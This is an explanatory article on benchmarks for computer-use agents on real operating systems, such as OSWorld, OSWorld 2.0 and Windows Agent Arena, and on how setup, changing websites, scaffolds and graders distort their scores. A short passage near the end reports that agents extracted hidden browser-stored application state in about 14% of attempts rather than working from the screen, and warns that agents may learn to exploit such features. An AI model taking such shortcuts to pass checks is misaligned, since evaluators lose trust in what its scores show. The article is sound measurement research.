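# Benchmarks for computer-use agents on real operating systems, and how reliably they are scored

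## What these benchmarks are and how one test runs

A computer-use benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring how well computer-use agents perform. A computer-use agent is an AI model, with the software around it, that operates a computer through its screen and input devices. Benchmarks on real operating systems give the agent a full copy of Ubuntu, Windows or macOS with ordinary programs installed, usually inside a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software, which testers can return to a saved state). The agent receives an instruction in plain language, looks at screenshots, moves the mouse and types. When it stops, a grader scores the attempt. In most of these benchmarks, the grader is a program that inspects the machine.

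Most of the tasks are things people do without thinking. OSWorld is the best-known of these benchmarks, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed it, gives the example of a request to duplicate the last two slides of an open presentation. Other OSWorld tasks include deleting Amazon's cookies from the browser and updating a bookkeeping spreadsheet from a folder of receipts.

### What a live machine changes

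Many earlier tests used recordings. Researchers recorded the screens and actions of people doing a task, and the model had to predict the next action from each recorded screen. Its clicks had no effect because no computer was running behind the picture. This made scoring easy, but only the route one person took counted as correct. For example, slides can be duplicated from a menu or with a keyboard shortcut, but a recording contains only one of the two. *Windows Agent Arena* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the main weakness of static tests, because an agent may solve a task in a way no human demonstrated.

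Simulated websites respond to an agent's actions, so the agent can find its own way through them. According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), a paper on measuring the speed of agents, the first computer-use benchmarks had synthetic interfaces, and later ones such as WebArena offered more realistic sites. But these tasks stay inside the browser, so they can't start in an email, pass through a spreadsheet and end in a folder. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, adds that such tests usually leave out ordinary actions like right-clicking, or holding down Ctrl to select several items.

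A real operating system removes both limits but makes grading harder. Because the agent can do anything a person can do on a computer, somebody has to write a program that recognises the right outcome however the agent reached it. WebArena uses 5 evaluation functions for 812 tasks, while OSWorld, by Xie and colleagues' count, has 134 for 369 tasks. That variety makes OSWorld realistic, but it also means many more evaluation functions that could be wrong.

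### One task from start to finish

The guide to OSWorld's task files gives an example based on an online tutorial. The user is reading a blog post in Chrome and wants to save it to the desktop as a PDF, with the default file name and no margins. A single text file contains the instruction, the commands that prepare the machine and the method for checking the result.

First the benchmark software returns the virtual machine to its snapshot, a saved state from before the agent touched anything. Then it runs the preparation commands. For the PDF task, it starts Chrome, starts a small relay program that lets software outside the machine reach the browser, and opens the blog post. For other tasks, it also copies files onto the machine or puts a program into a particular position, such as by turning a presentation to page five. Xie and colleagues deliberately made the agent often start in the middle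 of somebody's work, because people tend to want help halfway through a job and not just after switching the computer on.

The agent then gets the instruction and a first screenshot. It replies with an action, typically a line of code such as a command to press Ctrl and P. The software carries out the action, waits a moment, takes another screenshot and sends it back. If the wait is too short, the screenshot shows the old screen and the agent may treat the key press as failed; OSWorld's *DesktopEnv Interface Documentation* labels this setting critical. To create the PDF, the agent would probably open the print dialog, choose PDF as the destination, open the extra settings, set the margins to none, save, and pick the desktop as the folder.

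The attempt ends when the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL to report that the task is impossible, or uses up its step budget, which is the maximum number of observe-and-act turns it may take. The original experiments used a budget of 15.

The grader then fetches a file from the virtual machine, at one exact location and under one exact name. It creates a second PDF from the same web address to use as the correct version. A comparison function takes both files and returns a number between 0 and 1. Some tasks need an extra step before the comparison, such as saving an open document so that there is a file to compare. Inspect Evals' *OSWorld*, a version of the benchmark for the UK government's testing software, separates the scripted work into three phases called config, post-config and evaluate. The benchmark score is the average result over all tasks.

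The grader checks only the end state, so, as Epoch AI notes, an agent isn't penalized for reaching it through unexpected or unintended actions. An agent that ignored the print dialog and made the same PDF with a typed command would get the same score. This is reasonable for testing whether the work got done, but it makes the score weaker evidence of skill with a mouse.

Even a task this small can be scored wrongly. The grader looks for a file whose name contains the blog post's title. If the blogger changed the title, Chrome would presumably suggest a different file name, and the grader would miss a correct PDF on the desktop. OSWorld rates the chance of a change to the page as "medium". The grader could also pass a PDF that still had its margins if it compared only the text of the two files.

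### From OSWorld to OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld came out in April 2024. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on its 369 Ubuntu tasks, and they adapted 43 of these for Windows as a supplementary set. Ubuntu was the practical choice because it is free and open. The team left out macOS because it can't legally be installed on non-Apple machines. Eight of the 369 tasks depend on Google Drive and often fail to load. XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, which maintains the benchmark, says on the *OSWorld* project page that testers may skip these eight, so many published results cover 361 tasks.

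Microsoft released Windows Agent Arena in September 2024. Bonatti and colleagues adapted about two thirds of its 154 tasks from OSWorld and wrote the rest for Windows programs and settings. They kept OSWorld's format for describing tasks and its method of grading the final state, but corrected some of the starting conditions and graders. Because the two benchmarks share many tasks and a grading method, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests would be.

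macOSWorld (2025) filled the remaining gap, with tasks in file management, media, productivity and system settings. Its size varies with the user. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), a paper on training agents with generated images of screens, reports results on 231 English-language tasks, whereas *MMSkills* (2026), on reusable skills for visual agents, has 143. Both systems have newer benchmarks as well: *WindowsWorld* (2026) adds checks on intermediate steps, and *MacAgentBench* (2026) lets agents mix mouse and keyboard with shell commands.

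On 28 July 2025, OSWorld's maintainers replaced the original benchmark with a corrected edition, OSWorld-Verified. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent two months working through some 300 reported problems, including changed websites, ambiguous instructions and graders that rejected valid solutions. XLANG Lab and Epoch AI give somewhat different accounts of how much changed. XLANG Lab describes a policy of mainly fixing graders and rewording tasks only when necessary, while Epoch AI found that the update changed most task instructions and that another 10% or so changed afterwards. On either account, scores reported as OSWorld in 2024 and in 2026 come from different versions of the test.

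OSWorld 2.0, released on 26 June 2026, is much harder than the original OSWorld. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, compared with roughly two minutes for the original tasks. XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) built it because short tasks no longer revealed much; their paper, *OSWorld 2.0*, cites a score of 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They also replaced live third-party sites, such as email and banking, with 31 websites that they host themselves, so that the pages do not change between runs.

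On longer tasks, a single pass or fail hides partial progress, such as when an agent completes nine tenths of an expense claim but forgets the last form. OSWorld 2.0 therefore divides each task into separately scored requirements called checkpoints, with an average of about 27 per task. It reports both binary completion, which is the share of tasks in which the agent meets every requirement, and a partial score, which is the average weighted share of checkpoints met per task.

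### Four possible verdicts

Whether the agent did the work is one fact, and what the grader decided is another. Together they give four cases.

| | Grader marks it as a pass | Grader marks it as a fail |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent did the work** | Correct pass | False negative |
| **The agent did not do the work** | False positive | Correct fail |

A false negative is correct work that the grader marks as a failure. Epoch AI found that this could occur in a task about renting a car at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of the next month. The instruction doesn't specify a time of day, but the grader requires noon on both dates, so an agent that chose 10 a.m. would fail.

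A false positive is a failed attempt that the grader marks as a success. In another OSWorld task, the user complains that the spreadsheet cells are too big and asks to zoom out a little. The grader checks only that the zoom level is below its starting value of 260%. An agent that zoomed out to an unreadable 10% would pass.

A broken task is one that no agent can pass as released, because its instruction, environment or reference result is wrong. For example, one OSWorld task involves the machine's battery percentage, but the virtual machine has no battery. Every agent loses the same point on a broken task, whereas the false negative in the car rental task affects only some attempts, because an agent that happens to pick noon will pass.

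Broken tasks are easy to confuse with infeasible tasks, which benchmark designers made impossible on purpose to see whether an agent would notice. OSWorld had 30 infeasible tasks at release, about 8% of the total, and an agent passes them by outputting FAIL. XLANG Lab found that one of these tasks, about customising the background in VS Code, a code editor, had been labelled infeasible because the built-in options did not allow it, but agents managed it with an extension. Under the original label, an agent that solved the task would get 0, a false negative, and an agent that gave up would get 1, a false positive.

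### The score as a measurement

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that a benchmark score is the output of a pipeline rather than a direct observation of what an agent can do, and that errors can enter when people write the tasks, record the attempts, score them or report the results.

The effect of grading errors is simple arithmetic. Let *t* be the true share of attempts in which the agent did the work, *a* the share of successful attempts that the grader wrongly fails, and *b* the share of unsuccessful attempts that it wrongly passes. Then

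published score = *t*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *t*)*b*

Suppose a grader wrongly fails 5% of successful runs (false negatives) and wrongly passes 5% of failed ones (false positives). An agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time then scores 0.76 + 0.01, or 77%, while one that truly succeeds 20% of the time scores 0.19 + 0.04, or 23%. The strong agent's score is too low because it has more successes that can be wrongly failed, and the weak agent's is too high because it has more failures that can be wrongly passed. As agents improve, false negatives affect the score more. Broken tasks also limit the score, so if 5 tasks in 100 are broken, a flawless agent gets at most 95%.

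Repeating the test does not remove this kind of error, because a grader that accepts only noon will do so in every run. Averaging several runs does reduce the noise that comes from agents behaving somewhat differently each time.

Epoch AI judged that about 10% of OSWorld tasks had serious errors even after the 2025 repairs, counting wrong reference results and graders that were too strict or too lax. Dong and colleagues examined 57 attempts that OSWorld-Verified had scored as failures and found 47 genuine failures, 8 false negatives and 2 cases of broken tasks, so about one recorded failure in six was not the agent's fault. The sample is small, and they treat such figures as a sign that the problem is material, not as a precise rate. Because they examined only recorded failures, correcting the errors they found can only raise a score, and they did not estimate how many recorded passes were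 wrong.

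## Setting up the operating system and resetting it between tasks

Scoring errors can begin before the agent does anything. Every attempt at a task should start from the same state, with the same files on the disk, the same windows open and nothing left over from the previous attempt. If one agent starts with a spreadsheet open and another starts with an empty desktop, their scores aren't comparable. Setup faults are hard to notice because they usually produce a score of 0, which looks like a failure by the agent.

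### Building the starting state

Benchmark makers start a virtual machine from a base image, a file that contains a computer's whole disk with the operating system and programs already installed. They then save a snapshot of the machine.

OSWorld's tasks share snapshots, and the preparation commands in each task's text file download and open whatever that task needs. Saving a fully prepared snapshot for each task would be simpler, but Xie and colleagues decided against it because each snapshot would store a lot of hardware state unrelated to the task and take up gigabytes. At three gigabytes each, 369 snapshots would take up more than a terabyte. Text files are small and easy to check and correct, but the software has to rebuild the starting state for every attempt, so that state can differ between attempts.

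A virtual machine has its own operating system core, so the same method works for Ubuntu, Windows and macOS. Containers, which are sealed packages of software, are lighter, but they use the host computer's core, so a Linux server can't run Windows in one directly. A virtual machine also protects the host computer from an agent that deletes the wrong folder.

After each attempt, the benchmark has to undo everything the agent changed. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) does this for 28 Windows tasks, many of them in old office and clinical software, by starting each run in a fresh virtual machine made from a fixed base image. The machine writes all changes to a temporary layer on top of the image, and the benchmark deletes that layer after grading. The benchmark also records the relevant files and database rows before the agent starts, so that the grader can tell what the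 agent changed from what was already there.

### When setup goes wrong

In one OSWorld task, the user has a document open in LibreOffice Writer, a word processor, and asks the agent to insert a screenshot at the cursor. To put the cursor on the ninth line, the setup commands open the document and press the down key eight times, a hundredth of a second apart.

This works only if Writer has finished loading the document and placed the cursor on the first line. If it hasn't, the key presses have no effect and the cursor stays at the top. The agent then inserts the picture at the cursor, as the user asked, but on line one. A grader that checks for the picture at line nine would give it 0, a false negative caused by the setup even if the grader's code is sound. XLANG Lab found that dependencies of this kind had caused setup failures in multiple tasks.

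Whether the fault appears depends on how fast the machine is. XLANG Lab found that scores correlated with machine performance, a result it called "seemingly absurd". The problem got worse in the cloud, where a new machine fetches parts of its disk only when a program first needs them, so LibreOffice took a minute to open on its first launch. To speed this up, the team cut the disk image from 50 GB to 25 GB and changed the disk settings.

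They also changed the command that opens files so that the next command waits for it to finish, and adjusted the pauses between actions for different machine sizes. Waiting for a program to finish is more reliable than a fixed pause, because a pause that is long enough on one machine can be too short on a slower one.

Other faults came from things missing on the machine. Without the right fonts, LibreOffice documents came out with different formatting, so the team installed the fonts that the tasks needed. They also gave the video player VLC a dummy audio device. The task files had to be moved off Google Drive, which temporarily blocked everyone from downloading them whenever they became too popular. A blocked download could leave the agent without the document it was meant to work on, or the grader without the reference result it needed for comparison.

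The team spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the first release. But a check run on one computer in one week will miss faults that appear only on slower machines or busier days.

### Speed, realism and reproducibility

Testing agents on a real operating system is slow. Bonatti and colleagues estimate that typical agent benchmarks take 10 to 20 steps per task and 10 to 30 seconds per step. At the midpoints of those ranges, a task takes five minutes, and OSWorld's 369 tasks would take about 31 hours one after another. Testers can't speed up the clock, as they might in a physics simulation, because an operating system runs many processes independently. They have to run many machines at once, and the method differs for each benchmark.

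| Benchmark | Where the operating system runs | Reported speed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld since 2025 | Virtual machines on Amazon's cloud | Up to 50 at once; a full run in minutes | Testers rent the machines |
| Windows Agent Arena | Windows 11 virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud | A full run in as little as 20 minutes | Testers prepare their own Windows image |
| macOSWorld | Dedicated Macs on Amazon's cloud | About 15 minutes per reset | Slow, and hard to reproduce locally |
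| macOSArena | Virtual machines, each with a full disk copy | About 5 minutes to start | 40 GB of disk per machine |
| MacAgentBench | Virtual machines that share one base disk | About 30 seconds to start | Not Apple hardware; licence questions |

OSWorld began with VMware, a commercial program for running virtual machines on the tester's own computer. According to XLANG Lab, VMware used too much of the computer's resources, ran too slowly, and became awkward to download after Broadcom bought the company. In the summer of 2024 the team added QEMU, a free alternative, run inside Docker containers. One server could then run 8 or even 16 virtual machines. Moving to Amazon's cloud, AWS, raised the limit to about 50 and cut a full run from more than ten hours to minutes. It also made results easier to compare, since two laboratories can rent the same type of machine.

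XLANG Lab took the idea of cloud testing from Windows Agent Arena, in which each Docker container holds a Windows 11 virtual machine, the agent and the graders. A small server program inside Windows receives commands and sends back screenshots and files. The system divides the tasks evenly among cloud machines, using up to one machine per task.

Microsoft's licence prevents Bonatti and colleagues from distributing a ready-made Windows snapshot, so each tester downloads a trial copy from Microsoft and runs scripts that prepare it. If Microsoft changes the trial copy, two laboratories that follow the same instructions a year apart could presumably get different versions of Windows.

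Macs are harder still, because Apple's terms kept OSWorld's team from using macOS on other companies' hardware. macOSWorld uses rented, dedicated Macs, which are real Apple machines but slow to reset. *MacAgentBench* counts 202 tasks in macOSWorld, so on a single Mac, 15-minute resets alone would take about 50 hours. The MacAgentBench team supplied the table's figures for all three macOS benchmarks and has an interest in the comparison, but the gap between 15 minutes and 30 seconds is too large for that to matter much.

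The faster start comes from copy-on-write. All the virtual machines read from one shared base disk, which they cannot alter. When a machine saves a file, QEMU writes the change to a small layer belonging to that machine. This takes about 1 GB per machine, whereas macOSArena copies the whole 40 GB disk each time. To reset, the benchmark destroys the container and its layer, and the next task starts from the unchanged base disk.

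Apple's licence presumably still matters to anyone who runs such a container on an ordinary server. A virtual Mac may also behave differently from a real one. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a paper on a model trained for computer use, ran MacAgentBench on 30 physical Mac minis and kept the benchmark's setup and scoring rules. The model passed 69.2% of the 676 tasks, but the official grader gave 0 on all 12 clock tasks, which are worth about 1.8 percentage points. The cause could be a mismatch between the physical machines and the grader, or a fault in the grader alone.

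Updates to the operating system can also break graders. *MacAgentBench* adapted 63 tasks from macOSArena, but a newer version of macOS had changed the layout of some programs and the commands for controlling them by script. The old graders no longer worked, so *MacAgentBench* had to check each task and rewrite the graders. Freezing the base image prevents this, but agents are then tested on an increasingly outdated operating system.

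### Websites that change

Restoring a snapshot cannot reset a live website used in a task, because the site runs on an outside server. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld tasks, or about 36 of the usual 361, rely on live web data. For this estimate, one reviewer went through every task and a second checked a random sample.

Many websites have measures to block automated programs. XLANG Lab found that Google and shopping sites blocked agents as robots or showed them CAPTCHAs. The car rental site Budget.com added CAPTCHAs at some point. Other sites refused connections from certain network addresses or countries. The games shop Steam timed out, and NBA.com restricted access by location. So an agent could pass a task in one laboratory and fail it in another, even if it acted the same way in both.

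Sites also change for reasons unrelated to bots. Speedtest.net removed an export feature that one task depended on. Booking tasks expire when the dates pass or the venue stops taking reservations. XLANG Lab extended some booking periods from four months to eight or more and replaced a venue that was no longer available.

A blocked page or missing feature can make a task impossible, but a new layout may break only the grader. Epoch AI describes a task that asks for the cheapest New York hotel on TripAdvisor for two adults next weekend. The grader finds elements by their exact position in the page's code, something like the third box inside the second column. If TripAdvisor added a banner above them, the positions would shift, and an agent could find the right hotel but still score 0.

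Nearly all of these faults lower scores. If 12 of the 36 web-dependent tasks stopped working, an agent that would otherwise have passed them all would lose 3.3 points. That would hardly have mattered in 2024, when the best agent scored about 12%. But an agent that scores 83.5% fails only about 60 tasks, and those 12 could be a fifth of its failures. Once the tasks are repaired, its score rises again with no change in the agent.

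Xie and colleagues wrote graders that look up constantly changing information, such as a researcher's citation count, when they score the attempt. This is better than storing an answer that goes out of date, but the lookup can fail for the same reasons as the agent's visit, and the information might change between the agent's visit and the lookup.

OSWorld-Verified dealt with many of these problems one at a time. XLANG Lab sent some traffic through proxies, which are intermediate computers with different network addresses, and used a single fixed address for sites that ask for human verification. It replaced the ticket seller SeatGeek with Ticketek and changed some graders to check the web address instead of the page's code. It also labelled tasks that were likely to change again. These repairs have to continue as long as anyone uses the tasks, and XLANG Lab concluded that a future benchmark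 should have more controlled websites.

### OSWorld 2.0's own websites

OSWorld 2.0 uses imitations of the websites that contain information needed for a task. MailHub replaces Gmail, TeamChat replaces Slack and VaultBank replaces an online bank. Others imitate an expense system, a visa application or a vaccine booking service. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the invented names keep an agent that closes a tab from going to the real Gmail, and also avoid trademark and phishing concerns.

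Each site runs in its own container, and a routing program directs each browser address to the right container. The site stores its content, such as emails or account transactions, as JSON, a structured text format. A task author can open a management page, edit this content and save it as the starting state. Authors also make the details agree across sites, so that a hotel receipt in MailHub matches a payment in VaultBank. Before the agent starts, the setup software writes the saved state to the site and launches its container.

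Several agents can use the same site at once without seeing each other's work, because the site gives each browser a cookie with a user ID and keeps a separate copy of its content and uploaded files for each ID. A reset clears both the content and the uploads.

At the end of a task, the grader reads the site's stored state and any uploaded files, so it doesn't have to find a box at a certain position on a page, as the TripAdvisor task's grader does. For an expense claim, it can read the amount, account code and attachments from the site's records. The site's code is part of a numbered release of the benchmark, so it should change only when the release does.

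The separation from the live web is incomplete, so some unpredictability remains. Agents can still browse and search other sites, and the team sends all web traffic through a residential proxy, which makes it appear to come from a home connection.

The team's analysis suggests that environment faults persist. GPT-5.5 labeled the attempts of four models, and people checked the labels. One label covers cases where the state on screen plausibly differed from what the environment or grader recorded, for example because of a bad reset, an expired session or a missing file. It applied to 46 of 108 attempts by GPT-5.5, 46 by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43 by Claude Opus 4.7 and 33 by MiniMax M3.

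The 43% figure is not an error rate, because the labels can overlap. An attempt with a possible environment fault may also have failed through the agent's own mistakes. GPT-5.5 also labelled its own attempts, working from written reports of what had happened. Still, the figure is high enough that it would be worth having people review those attempts to find out how much environment faults lowered the score.

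### Messages that arrive during a task

The benchmark controls the sites, so it can change them while the agent is working. In 10 of the 108 tasks, new emails or TeamChat messages arrive partway through and alter what the agent should do.

In one of these tasks, the agent has to fill in a purchase order form according to a manager's rules in TeamChat. While it is reading colleagues' requests, a message arrives that makes an exception for a Canon camera. A later message corrects the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that reads the rules only once will submit the wrong form, even if it follows them perfectly. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook in order but missed one late approval, and that GPT-5.5 overwrote a row it was supposed to leave unchanged.

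The paper lists changing environments among the areas where agents are weakest, but the evidence is thin. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each completed 3 of the 10 such tasks, a higher share than either completed across the whole benchmark, while their partial scores were a few points below their averages. With ten tasks, one more success changes the completion rate by ten percentage points.

Injected messages also make it harder to give every agent the same test. If a message arrives after a fixed number of minutes, a fast agent will be further along than a slow one and may already have submitted the form. If it arrives after a fixed number of steps, agents that do several things in one step will be further along. Sending the message after an event, such as the agent opening a certain request, would avoid both problems, but an agent that never opened the request wouldn't get the message.

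### What the private sites leave out

A high score on TravelHub, the benchmark's booking site, is weak evidence that an agent could book a hotel on the real sites people use, which have pop-ups, changing menus and robot checks. The benchmark's private copies are probably also simpler than the originals, because a research team can't rebuild everything in Gmail or Salesforce. But when a live site blocks an agent, the reason is often the laboratory's network address rather than the agent's ability, so the private copies are better for comparing agents.

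They also limit what the benchmark can include. *OSWorld 2.0* acknowledges that some professions and kinds of work are underrepresented because their workflows are hard to recreate and host reliably.

An artificial environment can affect an agent's behaviour. In a visa application task, an agent noticed that the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000, and asked the user for a new certificate. The replacement appeared in a hidden folder under a random file name, with the same account number and deposit date as the original. The agent became suspicious and asked again. The paper presents this as good judgement, and it may be, but the folder and file name could also be side effects of how the benchmark delivers the file. A real user would probably have emailed it.

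Private sites may also give agents new shortcuts. In about 14% of the attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agent extracted hidden application state, such as data stored in the browser, instead of relying on the screen. Real websites also store data in the browser, but unlike these copies, they don't all share one framework. OSWorld 2.0 warns that agents may learn to exploit such features over time.

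## Giving the agent the screen, mouse and keyboard

An AI model takes in text and images and returns text, so it needs other software to operate a computer. This software, known as the scaffold, turns the screen into an image for the model and turns the model's reply into mouse movements and key presses. The scaffold also determines how much the model sees and how much it can do at once, and these choices can change a score as much as switching to a different model.

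### One click, with numbers

In the earlier task of saving a blog post as a PDF, suppose the print dialog is open, the settings are right and the agent only has to click Save. The scaffold captures the whole screen, including the mouse pointer. OSWorld's default screen is 1920 by 1080 pixels, which Xie and colleagues chose because it was the most common size in 2023.

The scaffold may shrink the screenshot before sending it. At 1280 by 720, the image has 44% of the original pixels. The model receives it along with the instruction, a description of the available actions and some record of earlier steps. It finds the Save button and replies with the button's position in the image, say 840 pixels from the left and 460 from the top. The real screen is 1.5 times as wide and as tall, so the scaffold has to convert both numbers:

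x = 840 × 1920 / 1280 = 1260

y = 460 × 1080 / 720 = 690

It then runs `pyautogui.click(1260, 690)` inside the virtual machine, using PyAutoGUI, a Python package that controls the mouse and keyboard. Chrome responds as it would to a person's click. Key presses need no conversion, and `pyautogui.hotkey('ctrl', 'p')` opens the print dialog wherever the pointer is.

Some interfaces use a fixed scale from 0 to 999 instead of pixels. On that scale, the Save button is at about 656 across and 638 down, which converts back to 1261 and 690 on the real screen. The one-pixel rounding error doesn't matter for a button. But if the scaffold treated 656 and 638 as screen pixels, the click would land about 600 pixels too far left, even though the agent had located the button correctly.

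Companies that sell models may also supply a computer tool. In OSWorld 2.0, the Claude models use Anthropic's tool and the others write pyautogui code. With a tool, the model returns a structured request, such as a left click with two coordinates, and the scaffold translates it into a command for the machine. This step can also introduce errors. The *cua-speedrun* team built a test program that records the keyboard and mouse inputs it receives and compares them with the intended ones, and found several input errors in widely used computer-use tools. A faulty tool could enter the wrong formula in a spreadsheet even when the agent sent the right one.

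After each action, the scaffold waits before taking the next screenshot. OSWorld 2.0 waits three seconds. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task when limited to one action at a time, so the waits alone would take about 16 minutes per task.

Shortening the pause between an action and the next screenshot doesn't necessarily save time. The pause lasts two to three seconds in standard systems, and *cua-speedrun* cut it to between 2 and 28 milliseconds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took an average of 99.0 seconds to finish its tasks, up from 89.5. In one case, it opened a Save As dialog, received a screenshot taken before the dialog appeared, and asked for another 5.8 seconds later. The agent could have requested a short wait, but current models do this poorly.

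OSWorld lets the model output DONE or FAIL to end the attempt, or WAIT to give a slow program time to respond. OSWorld 2.0 also has ASK_USER, which sends a question to a simulated user. The scaffold has to describe these signals to the model. If it left out FAIL, an agent could recognise every infeasible task and still get no credit for any of them.

Small changes in wording may also affect how models behave. In April 2026, Inspect Evals changed its version of OSWorld to remind a model to submit its work if it stops without calling a tool. The maintainers warn that this one-sentence reminder may lead models to submit earlier.

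### When the model and the scaffold don't match

*Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the scaffold, or harness, affects the scores of agents that use a graphical user interface (GUI). The researchers ran eight models on the same 55 OSWorld tasks with 126 scaffold configurations. Some configurations give the model a single tool that handles every action, with screen positions from 0 to 999. Others give it a separate function for each kind of action, such as clicking or dragging, with positions in pixels.

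In one comparison, changing only this interface reversed the ranking of two models. With the single tool, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash Next averaged 81.6 out of 100 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 averaged 32.7. With separate functions, Qwen3.8 Flash Next averaged 28.9 and Kimi K3 averaged 87.7.

One of the tasks was to insert an audio file into a presentation. With the single tool, Qwen3.8 Flash Next finished it in 13 steps. With separate functions, the model gave the position of its first click as `x=[780], y=[126]`. The brackets turn each number into a list, and the scaffold accepted only whole numbers. The scaffold sent the same request up to three times, got an invalid reply each time and ended the attempt before the mouse had moved. An attempt that ends this way automatically scores 0, which is little evidence of whether the model can use presentation software.

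This scaffold was strict, since it didn't tell the model what was wrong with an invalid reply. When Zhao and colleagues added an error message, the model recovered from 98.7% of its invalid replies within the three tries. But formatting doesn't explain the whole gap. With separate functions, 20 of the 55 attempts ended after repeated format errors, and another 16 ran out of steps. With the single tool, two attempts ended after repeated format errors and two ran out of steps.

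Some models are much less sensitive to configuration than others. With the best and worst tenth of configurations excluded, GPT-6 Astra's average scores ranged from 84 to 94, while Kimi K3's ranged from 33 to 91. Each configuration ran only once per task, but a range as wide as Kimi K3's is hard to explain by chance. A published score therefore describes a model in a particular scaffold, and the same model may do much better or worse in another.

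### What the agent sees

The simplest observation is a screenshot alone. The scaffold can also supply the accessibility tree, the operating system's text description of the windows, buttons and fields on screen. It exists mainly for assistive software such as screen readers. Each entry gives an element's type and state, and often its position, which lets the model look up where a button is instead of estimating from the screenshot.

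A third option is to draw numbered boxes on the screenshot. The model then replies with "click 14", and the scaffold looks up the position of box 14. Xie and colleagues compared these options in 2024:

| Model | Screenshot alone | Screenshot and accessibility tree | Numbered marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 5.3% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 11.2% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.4% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
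| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4% | 4.4% | 6.7% |

The tree more than doubled the scores of both OpenAI models. GPT-4o did just as well with the tree alone, at 11.4%, which suggests that it got little from the screenshot. Numbered marks helped three of the models and slightly hurt GPT-4o. Marks have two weaknesses on a desktop. A spreadsheet can fill the screen with boxes, and some tasks need a position that has no box, such as a point in the middle of a photograph.

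These models are long out of date, and the extra help matters less now. Xie and colleagues predicted that screenshots alone would prevail in the long run. Not every program provides a good accessibility tree, and even a trimmed one can take tens of thousands of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. OSWorld 2.0 gives every model screenshots only. The *cua-speedrun* team also used only screenshots, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 91% on a sample of 50 OSWorld tasks.

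Other benchmarks still provide text. *EnvOS* (2026), a paper on how agents cope with changed environments, gives its agent a screenshot, part of the page's text and a numbered list of the page's elements. According to the paper, its scores aren't directly comparable with those from other interfaces.

Shrinking screenshots has mixed effects. GPT-4V did worse with smaller screenshots in the 2024 tests, but Xie and colleagues still expected full-size coordinates and didn't convert the model's answers. Some of the loss may have come from that rather than from blurred text. When the model could use numbered marks instead of coordinates, shrinking the image to 768 by 432 helped, though that test used only a tenth of the tasks. Zhao and colleagues, whose scaffold converted the coordinates, found that smaller images helped Qwen3.8 Flash Next and hurt DeepSeek v4.1 Flash.

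The scaffold also determines how much of the earlier session the model is given. Xie and colleagues supplied the three most recent screenshots and actions, while Inspect Evals keeps one screenshot by default. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3.8 Flash Next averaged 76.9 with one screenshot and 84.9 with three, and using four or more did not raise the score further. When the scaffold replaced the full written record with short descriptions of earlier actions, all eight models scored 7 to 24 points lower.

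### One action or several at a time

In the basic loop, the model chooses one action, sees the result and chooses the next. Filling in a form with ten fields might take twenty rounds of clicking and typing. Batching lets the model send several actions in one reply, which the scaffold carries out in order. This saves time, but the model chooses the later actions without seeing what the earlier ones did. If a warning box opens after the second action, text typed by later actions may go into the wrong window.

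*OSWorld 2.0* tested two Claude models both ways, with the same tasks and a limit of 500 steps:

| Model | Actions per step | Tasks completed | Partial score | Steps per task | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | 191 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | 482 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | 597 |

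Batching roughly halved the number of steps for both models. Opus 4.8 also completed about two more of the 108 tasks, and Opus 4.7 completed between four and five more, though Opus 4.7's partial score stayed flat. With one run per setting, differences this small could be chance.

On shorter tasks, batching actions seems to save time without changing the score. When the *cua-speedrun* team limited GPT-6 Astra to one action per reply, the model still scored 91.6% on OSWorld, but the average task took 183 seconds instead of 127.

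Batching might help more on long tasks because it stretches the step budget. *OSWorld 2.0* labels 26 of 108 attempts by Opus 4.7 as substantially limited by steps or time, and the scores for those attempts match those from its one-action run. Only one attempt by GPT-5.5, which always batches, has this label. But GPT-5.5 also works differently, so batching may not fully explain the gap.

Batching also makes step counts hard to compare. Opus 4.7 fitted an average of 3.7 actions into each batched step. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on training computer-use models, found a similar average, 3.83, for a GPT model on another benchmark. It cautions that fewer steps don't mean the work was shorter. A limit of 100 steps may allow one agent 100 actions and another nearly 400.

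### Terminals and application tools

An agent can often avoid the mouse by using a terminal, a window for typing commands. It can rename a thousand files with one command, or change a spreadsheet with a short Python script. Some scaffolds provide a separate tool for running code, but an agent without one can still open a terminal on Ubuntu by pressing Ctrl+Alt+T.

*Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained to combine screen actions with terminal commands. On OSWorld-Verified, terminal commands made up 40.7% of its actions and appeared in 92.0% of tasks. Many of these commands may only have looked up a file or checked a result, so the 92.0% figure doesn't show how many tasks the agent solved without the screen.

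Application tools go a step further: the scaffold offers ready-made functions for particular programs, so an agent could change a setting with one call instead of looking for it in a menu. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) added 158 such tools for seven common applications. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to outside tools.

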